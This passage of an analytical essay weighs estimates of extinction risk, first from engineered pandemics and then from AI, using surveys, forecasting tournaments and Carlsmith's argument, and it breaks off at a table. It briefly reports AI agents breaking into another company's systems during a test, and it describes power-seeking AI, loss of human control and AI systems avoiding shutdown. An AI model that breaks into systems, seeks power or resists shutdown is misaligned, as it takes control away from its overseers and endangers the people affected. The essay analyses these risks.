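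## How likely is an engineered pandemic, and could it end humanity?

Analysts have far more data on pandemics than on nuclear wars, but almost all of it concerns natural diseases. No pandemic is known to have come from a pathogen that people modified or created, though a few researchers suspect that Covid-19 did. To estimate the risk of an engineered pandemic, analysts use records of natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and biological attacks, but each of these leaves out something important.

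### Natural epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled a list of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective drugs later changed how epidemics ended. For the 182 epidemics with a known duration and death toll, they calculated intensity, the share of the world's population killed per year. The 1918 influenza was the most intense, at 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year. They estimate that an epidemic at least that intense now happens about once every 400 years on average, compared with once every 91 years around 1918, when new epidemics were breaking out more often.

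Covid-19 killed about 0.33 people per 1,000 a year in its first 72 weeks, on the official count, and Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic of that intensity every 59 years. The 1918 influenza was therefore 17 times as intense but only about seven times as rare. (Covid-19 might have been up to eight times as deadly if people had done nothing to slow it. An epidemic that intense would come about once every 209 years.)

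Other recent estimates for a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 are slightly higher. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, put the chance at 2% to 3% a year. They simulated many possible epidemics, because those that occurred are only a small sample of those that could have. Joi (2024), in *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*, reports that a Lancet Commission on premature deaths put the chance of a pandemic with more than 25 million deaths at 23% within ten years and 48% within 25, both equivalent to 2.6% a year. The Center for Global Development, which published some of Madhav and colleagues' work, puts the chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills about 10 million people at 4.2% a year.

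These figures agree well, partly because several come from the same modelling. They are still much better evidence than anyone has for the yearly chance of a nuclear war. But 25 million deaths is only 0.3% of humanity, and Madhav and colleagues deliberately left out laboratory accidents and attacks.

### Laboratory escapes

In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier began spreading again, first in China and the Soviet Union and then around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950. A virus that had been circulating unnoticed would have mutated much more, so researchers generally think somebody had kept it frozen and it got out through a laboratory accident or a badly prepared vaccine trial. The pandemic was fairly mild, partly because many older people were already immune. Human error probably caused it, but the virus was a natural strain rather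 than an engineered one.

Covid-19 may also have begun with a laboratory accident. It first appeared in Wuhan, which had both a market selling live wild animals and a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. In 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence pointed to a natural jump from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, and mostly have low confidence in their conclusions. The answer would not change the overall frequency of pandemics, but it might move Covid-19 from the count of natural pandemics to the count of accidental ones.

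The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament sensibly weighted such cases by their probability. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that if experts thought there was a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, it would count as 0.3 of an escape. Someone who is sure about 1977 and gives Covid-19 a 30% chance would count 1.3 such pandemics in the 81 years since 1945, or 1.6% a year. At 90% for Covid-19, the figure would be 2.3% a year. The small number of cases creates more uncertainty than this difference does. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single event in 81 years is compatible with any yearly rate from about 0.03% to 7%.

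Less serious accidents are more common, and governments sometimes hide them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. For more than a decade, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax barely spreads between people, so the outbreak went no further. The record is good evidence that dangerous pathogens escape from laboratories, but we can learn little from it about how far an engineered one would spread.

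### Deliberate attacks

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) list eleven countries that ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and count 18 cases in which states used or may have used such weapons between 1915 and 2000. That is about a 20% chance of use a year, which they halve because many cases came during great-power wars. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War caused about 330 casualties each on average, though one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

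Terrorists have killed few people with pathogens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review that found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, including hoaxes and threats, only one of which killed anybody. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a researcher at an American army laboratory. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that Swiss life scientists pointed to those letters as the only large-scale misuse of research so far, and that most of them thought the risk of misuse was very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats.

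Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had several thousand members, some with advanced training in chemistry and biology. It killed 22 people with nerve agents in the 1990s, but its attempts to make an anthrax weapon failed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the cult wanted biological weapons in order to cause human extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) says this is false in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. Whatever Aum wanted, it had scientists and was willing to kill strangers, so its failure suggests that biological weapons are hard to make. Biosecurity practitioners also told Olvera that these weapons are hard to make, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*.

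No deliberate attack has caused a pandemic. By the same calculation as for nuclear war, 81 years without one rules out only a yearly chance above about 3.6%. That limit applies to a period when very few people could have made a suitable pathogen, so it may not hold in the future.

Many tournament forecasters doubted that a government would want such a weapon, because it couldn't aim a contagious disease at its enemies and keep it away from its own people. This is a good reason to expect few attacks, but it applies less to a state without nuclear weapons that wants a deterrent it hopes never to use, or to a group that wants to kill everyone.

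### Three estimates of the extinction risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie combined these records with assumptions and expert opinion to estimate the yearly risk of extinction in three ways.

The simplest approach used the 2008 Oxford conference survey, in which the median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. If the risk is constant, that is about 1 in 4,500 a year.

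Millett and Snyder-Beattie started their accident-based estimate with a risk assessment that Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, wrote for the American government. It covered research that makes dangerous viruses more contagious or more deadly. Gryphon put the chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this because Gryphon thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents. They then multiplied by four, assuming that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Finally, they assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would be an existential catastrophe.

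They also used power laws to extrapolate from past attacks and wars. For terrorism, they assumed one biological attack a year and an exponent of 0.5, which implies that about 1 in 71,000 attacks would kill more than 5 billion people. For war, they assumed a new war every two years, an exponent of 0.41, and a 10% chance that a war killing more than 5 billion people would do so with biological weapons. In both cases, they assumed that a tenth of the biological attacks or wars that killed this many people would lead to extinction.

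| Method | Yearly risk of extinction | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 4,500 | 2.2% |
| Accidents and misuse in research | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law for terrorism | 1 in 700,000 | 0.014% |
| Power law for war | 1 in 2 million | 0.005% |

The highest figure is about 14,000 times the lowest, partly because survey respondents can account for future technology, whereas the other methods project past rates forward. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think better biotechnology is the main source of future risk, so they call their lower estimates conservative. The accident-based estimate also covers only one kind of research.

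The methods also give different results because they rely on different guesses about what happens after a pandemic begins. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary". If they had chosen 1 in 100, the top of the accident-based range would be 1 in 12,500 a year, within a factor of three of the survey estimate.

The accident-based range also helps show what Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 (3.3%) over a century would require. At the bottom of the range, the chance that this kind of research causes any pandemic in a century is 1.6%, so it couldn't produce a 3.3% risk even if every pandemic it caused killed everyone. At the top, we should expect 0.8 pandemics a century, and about 1 in 24 of them would have to end humanity to match Ord's estimate. Ord could reasonably say that the danger also comes from military programmes and from techniques that don't exist yet, but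 then most of his estimate has to come from sources with no accident rate to measure.

### How far can a power law stretch?

Suppose 100 attacks each kill at least one person. If the exponent is 0.5, multiplying the death toll by 100 makes an attack ten times rarer. About ten of the attacks should kill more than 100 people, and about one should kill more than 10,000. The same rule gives a figure for a million deaths or 5 billion without any further data, which makes it a convenient but risky way to estimate the chance of extinction.

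Small errors in the exponent grow with the distance. The table shows the share of fatal attacks that would exceed two death tolls.

| Exponent | More than 1,000 deaths | More than 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | 1 in 6 million |

An analyst with data on a few dozen attacks would struggle to tell an exponent of 0.4 from one of 0.5, because the probabilities they imply differ only twofold at 1,000 deaths, even though they differ ninefold at 5 billion.

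The terrorism estimate has a more basic problem. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula starts from an assumed one attack a year that kills at least one person, but in the review they cite, only one bioterrorism incident in 42 years killed anyone. That rate would lower their estimate from 1 in 700,000 a year to about 1 in 30 million. The formula's exponent comes from past attacks with chemical as well as biological weapons, and their example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is Aum's use of nerve gas, which injured far more people than it killed. Nerve gas also doesn't spread from person to person, so it is hard to see why its casualties should help predict how often a contagious disease would kill billions.

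A power law fitted to small disasters can be trusted for much larger ones only if the same process produces both. Very large disasters might be rarer than the fitted curve predicts, because people react as a disaster grows and the number of possible victims is limited. They might also be more common, if the worst disasters have different causes. The forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, which fits power laws to epidemic deaths since 1500, accepts both possibilities and treats the result as a reasonable prior.

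This objection applies even to the much better data on natural epidemics. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extend their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and estimate that one should now happen at least once every 12,000 years on average. At that rate, there would have been about 17 such pandemics in the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. This doesn't refute the estimate, because people lived in small, scattered groups for most of that time. But their data are weak evidence about a pandemic this large. The most intense epidemic they included, the 1918 influenza, killed less than 1% of humanity a year, and one that killed half of humanity in a year would be nearly 90 times as intense.

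### What limits the death toll?

A pandemic would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million people to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. How many people it infects therefore matters at least as much as how deadly it is. A disease that infected 95% of humanity and killed everyone it infected would still leave 410 million people alive.

Several things normally stop a disease from coming close to that. A pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection often works against the deadliest strains. Some people have rare genetic resistance, and others live in places an infection may never reach. People also change their behaviour. Thorstad cites an estimate that restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province had cut Covid-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020.

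Disease has seldom wiped out a species. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention some amphibians but only one mammal, a Christmas Island rat. Their worst human examples are Native American peoples who had no immunity to European diseases and often caught several at once. The Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population. If the same share of people died worldwide, 164 million would survive.

Engineering might remove some of these limits. Some known diseases kill almost everyone who goes untreated, and some pathogens have infected more than 95% of a population, but no known disease combines all the worst traits. Natural selection is unlikely to produce that combination, but a person could aim for it and also try to defeat vaccines and treatments. For this reason, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing every country's health system up to international standards would cut deaths from ordinary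 biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence that making better pathogens is difficult. It employed 9,000 scientists at its height, according to Ord, but Thorstad quotes a weapons specialist who concluded that in twenty years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. However, Soviet scientists wanted weapons that would help win a war, and they were working with the biology of the 1970s and 1980s.

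Some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Snyder-Beattie has since argued, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, that governments should stockpile reusable respirators. A $10 respirator that lasted 20 years would cost 50 cents per person a year. To prevent extinction, respirators would only need to reach enough people to keep some communities going.

A pandemic could also cause an existential catastrophe if civilisation collapsed and the survivors never recovered. Unlike a nuclear war, it would leave farms, power stations and libraries standing and would not block sunlight. Ord notes that plague killed between a quarter and a half of the people in some regions without bringing down civilisation across a continent. There is no comparable evidence about the effects of a 90% death rate worldwide, which might leave too few people with the right skills in any one place.

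### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Some of the scientists had worked towards making such cells. Nobody has made one yet, and they thought it would take at least another decade. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack them.

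The forum post *moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* stresses that this warning is specifically about bacteria that feed on organic matter. Mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, partly because they couldn't use ordinary cells to reproduce.

If the scientists are right, several of the usual limits on a pandemic's death toll would be much weaker. A disease that spreads only between people slows as it runs out of people to infect, and it might never reach a remote island. A bacterium that could live in soil and infect wild animals might persist without human hosts, and might damage the crops that survivors would need. Nobody knows whether mirror bacteria could thrive outdoors, where much of the available food would have the wrong molecular structure for them.

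The scientists gave no probability of extinction, so their warning can't be added to the table of estimates, but it does show a limit of forecasting from past events. No past epidemic, accident or attack involved anything like mirror life, so an analyst who relied only on those records would never have included it. The warning is also a more hopeful precedent than most in this field, because the people best placed to create the hazard noticed it years in advance and asked their colleagues to stop.

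### Is the risk exaggerated?

Thorstad thinks that Ord's 1 in 30 estimate is far too high and that Ord gives hardly any argument for it. He responds to each piece of Ord's evidence. Laboratories have accidents, but the American government's roughly thousand-page risk assessment modelled nothing worse than 80 million deaths. The Soviet Union built up huge stocks of pathogens but didn't get a decisive weapon. Biotechnology is becoming cheaper and more widely available, but this doesn't show that it will soon enable anyone to kill everybody. Thorstad adds that the published calculations, including Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power laws, give risks orders of magnitude below Ord's figure, and that even these are poorly supported.

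Thorstad also argues that anyone who puts the risk as high as 1 in 30 should have detailed evidence, because most imaginable events have a negligible chance of ending humanity, perhaps one in ten billion or much less. He thinks Ord instead offers facts that sceptics already accept, followed by questions about what might happen if the wrong people got hold of the technology.

Commenters on Thorstad's post replied that he sometimes tests the wrong thing. To make Ord's figure for natural pandemics look absurd, he asks whether 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would include even one existential catastrophe. But Covid-19 killed only a small share of the people it infected, and a fairer test would use 10,000 different pandemics, some of them much deadlier. Another reply is that Ord's estimate covers the whole century. Nobody in 2023 could have empirical evidence about what amateurs will be able to do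 in 2085, so the lack of it proves little. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that warnings about help from AI also rest on limited evidence, but this proves little for the same reason.

These replies show that the risk could be higher than past events suggest, but not that it is 1 in 30. Thorstad is right that Ord's book doesn't show that either.

Thorstad has weaker support for his claim that most experts are deeply sceptical. He relies here mainly on a weapons specialist and two papers, one of which calls it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks, rather than on a survey of the field. The tournament's biology specialists, whose median estimate for extinction was about 1%, are also poor evidence of what the field thinks. Williams reports that only seven of them answered the final survey, that eight of the original fourteen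 were graduate students, and that the organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. The specialists' answers on laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons were also similar to the superforecasters', even though the specialists were far more worried about extinction. Either they had some other route to extinction in mind, or their estimate for extinction had little to do with their views on particular routes.

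### Evidence that nobody will publish

Some people who worry about engineered pandemics say that the strongest evidence is missing from the debate because publishing it would be dangerous. A detailed account of how a pathogen could kill everyone might help somebody make one. Because of this risk, the tournament's organisers asked for no written reasoning on their questions about human extinction from pathogens, so there are no arguments to compare with the numbers. Thorstad complains that he has struggled to get people to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be.

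The concern about publication is reasonable, because governments have concealed important facts before. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, the largest in history. Anyone estimating the risk from public information in 1980 would have missed it. So the lack of any publicly known programme to build an extinction-level weapon is only modest evidence that none exists.

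But secrecy can hide reassuring evidence too. People who run weapons programmes don't publicise their failures, and a careful explanation of why some pathogen would not work could help an attacker see which problems to solve. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the unpublished evidence would raise the estimate. If worried researchers would claim to have alarming secret evidence whether it was strong or weak, their claim should hardly change anyone's mind.

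A partial solution would be to show the evidence in confidence to a mixed panel that included sceptics such as Thorstad, and publish only the panellists' probability estimates from before and after they saw it. If the sceptics' estimates rose sharply, outsiders would have some reason to worry more without learning anything dangerous. Until someone does this, the public evidence gives readers good reason to think that engineered pandemics could kill many millions of people, but much weaker support for any particular probability that one would kill everyone.

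## What do surveys of AI researchers and forecasters find?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so most published probabilities come from asking people. Their answers range from less than 1% to more than 50%. Much of that variation depends on whom the pollsters asked and which outcome they asked about.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

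In the main question on extreme risk, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher estimates. Across all versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a chance of at least 25%.

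Concern probably rose between the 2023 survey and the latest one, but by less than the medians suggest. The median answer to the same question doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their minds. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

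Researchers also expect powerful AI sooner than they used to. AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. All three surveys predate the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

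### What the wording changes

AI Impacts asks about extinction in three ways and assigns each respondent one version at random. One is the general question above, another adds "within the next 100 years", and the third asks about extinction or disempowerment that happens because people can't control advanced AI.

In 2023 the median was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the third, which asked about loss of control. These medians can't all be right, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Each respondent saw only one version, so no one gave inconsistent answers. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written to answer criticisms of the survey, Grace concludes only that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more.

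Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task, respondents gave an even chance by 2042, but when it asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two events differ slightly, but machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The 56-year gap suggests many respondents had no settled view before they read the question.

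The answer format may matter too. Karger and colleagues gave one group of people the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for probabilities in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers were equally sensitive to format, their estimates of 5% or 10% might mean very little.

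Grace doubts that they are. She argues that someone who really meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers, whereas the lightning result suggests they would give lower ones. Her reply is good if respondents have a tiny number in mind and report it badly, but weaker if they have no number in mind, because the format of the question could then largely determine the answer.

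It is also unclear what outcome respondents had in mind. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could mean a world in which people live comfortably but AI systems make all the important decisions. Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% or 10% is for literal extinction, and thinks there is some evidence that the share is low. The survey's median therefore isn't directly comparable with the 3% chance that the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave to fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

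Answers to other questions also suggest that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. This is probably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace criticises for its 4% response rate. It would be odd for so few to name existential risk if most researchers firmly put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, which is a very high chance of losing everything. But a person can consistently hold that estimate and worry more about something else, especially if she expects the catastrophe to be far off.

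### Who answers, and who doesn't

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys often say that people worried about AI are more likely to take part. Grace's replies to this criticism mostly concern the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Professional AI safety researchers were probably more likely than others to take part, but there are not many of them. Only 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

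Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or very little also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote their fears, so the result can't be due to committed campaigners. But if people who have barely thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the median may reflect a general impression more than expertise in AI.

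Grace also checked whether some groups were less likely to answer. Women took part about two-thirds as often as the average researcher, and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk. These biases would shift the results in opposite directions, and neither looks large.

None of this can show what the 90% who did not respond to the latest round would have said. About 760 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, equal to 4% of the addresses that AI Impacts wrote to. The survey is good evidence that hundreds of published AI researchers take the danger seriously and that the concern is not confined to a fringe. It is much weaker evidence that the median for the whole profession is 10% rather than, say, 4%.

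The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most capable systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its names. Their staff know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but their jobs and shares depend on AI. Nobody has shown whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

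### A catastrophe that starts at a million deaths

A second large project produced far more alarming headlines, but it used a much milder definition of disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, panellists answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 panellists completed them all.

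The panel considered 24 risks, including fraud, unemployment, cyberattacks and AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones. Panellists rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

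The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger, both figures fell to about 12%, and the figure for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%.

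We can learn almost nothing about extinction from these numbers, because they also cover much smaller catastrophes. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that the different kinds of harm are not well matched in severity. A permanent authoritarian regime, which also counts as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

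Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's 21.5% is at least 60 times as high, but it covers disasters as small as 1/800 of that size. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the different definitions and how much from the different people asked.

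Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom put themselves forward, and note that such people may be more worried than other AI experts. Each panellist also rated only his or her own specialities, which may be the risks that person fears most. The published figures are means, which a few very worried panellists could have raised well above the median. In AI Impacts' survey, the mean was nearly twice the median.

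Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for the 18 risks, because the categories overlap and the same events could cause several of the disasters at once. For example, a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance of catastrophe from each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the panel saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm, as if the panel had made one estimate for AI as a whole.

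### Other groups, other answers

A small poll at Harvard provides the strongest evidence that the choice of respondents matters. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees at an event about AI risk answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2% in 2023. The typical attendee chose the 40% to 60% band.

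The audience alone could account for most of the difference between the polls, because people who choose to attend an evening event about AI and extinction are not a random sample. The questions also differed. The Harvard organisers added the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine a future in which nobody slows AI down, and they had people choose from ranges instead of writing in their own answer. The polls were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time.

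Worried experts may also differ from unworried ones in how well they know the arguments. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The arguments may persuade people who learn them, or people who already worry may seek them out while those who find the subject silly don't. A survey that questions each person once can't distinguish between these explanations, and in the AI Impacts data, how much respondents had thought about the subject is only weakly linked to how concerned they were.

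The most recent poll of researchers shows how much results can depend on an imprecise question. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 30% thought it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

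The terms "very plausible" and "major risk" don't give a probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully call that a major risk to humanity. With only 103 respondents, the 30% figure could also easily be off by nine points either way, even if they were a random sample.

Reports of the same poll can also give different impressions. Playtech.ro's headline says that almost 40% of respondents want to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half want to slow or stop it. Both could be true, since the second figure includes those who want a complete stop and the first may not. In 2024, AI Impacts asked its respondents which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about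 the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

The table sets the main probability estimates side by side.

| Who answered | What has to happen | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
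| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2024 | The same | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same | No limit | Mean 50.5% |
| AI risk experts, Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | More than 1 million dead, $100 billion lost or similar harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The two AI Impacts rows and the Harvard row use almost the same outcome, so most of the difference between them comes from the respondents and the date. The two tournament rows use the same outcome and deadline but differ by a factor of eight. Comparing the last row with the others requires an estimate of how often a disaster that kills a million people goes on to kill almost everyone.

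### Individual estimates in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, publicly agreed that the danger was real. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

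Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, gave the BBC a similar number. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he said a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said "nobody knows how to estimate it". NDTV omits the second remark and reports that Hinton says there is a 10% chance.

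Hubinger, Hinton and the median AI researcher all give a figure of 10%, but Hubinger is much more pessimistic than the median researcher. His estimate covers only the deaths of all humans within ten years, whereas the survey question includes disempowerment and has no deadline. A 10% risk in every decade would amount to a 65% risk over a century, though this calculation doesn't apply if Hubinger thinks the danger is concentrated in the next few years, as he may well do. Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are also not clearly independent, since Hinton gave his opinion in the same week that Hubinger's number was in the news.

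Some prominent people prefer not to give a probability. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, calls human extinction the most likely outcome.

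Others think the numbers have no scientific basis. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. She has a point, because everyone still being alive in 2036 would not refute a 10% forecast. But it would not refute a 0.1% forecast either, so her objection gives no reason to prefer a low estimate to a high one.

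Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objects more specifically that designing a lethal virus on a computer is very different from making one. Every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, he says, and most attempts would fail. This is a good reason to lower the estimated chance of extinction from such a virus, but it doesn't affect the estimates for routes that need no virus. Soares would reply that he is worried about systems far better at biology than Xing or anyone else.

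Journalists chose all of these people because they had something striking to say, so their opinions are weak evidence of what most people in the companies think. According to IBTimes Australia, Coxon claims that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before 2030, but he also says that many at OpenAI don't grasp how high the stakes are, while people at Anthropic understand them well. An anonymous survey of technical staff at the leading companies would test his claim much better than resignations and posts do.

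### Why the language models' 10% adds little

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' general question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' in the latest survey. The models' answers were much closer together, with the middle 90% running from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023.

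The 241 similar answers may be closer to one repeated answer than to 241 independent ones, because developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys and news reports about them. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also adjust how their models respond to sensitive questions, which could push the answers towards a moderate figure. Kauk therefore doubts that the 10% is an independent judgment.

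The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as simple repetition of published estimates. Kauk suggests testing whether models would still give such answers if developers kept those estimates out of the training data.

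## How can a probability of AI catastrophe be argued for without precedents?

An analyst can support an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe with a chain of argument that readers can check, whereas a survey respondent can answer "10%" without explaining the number. The best-known argument of this kind is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work.

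### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith examines a route to disaster in which people build AI systems whose objectives differ from what they intended, the systems seek power because power helps with almost any objective, and humanity permanently loses control. He has in mind systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They can also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

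| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
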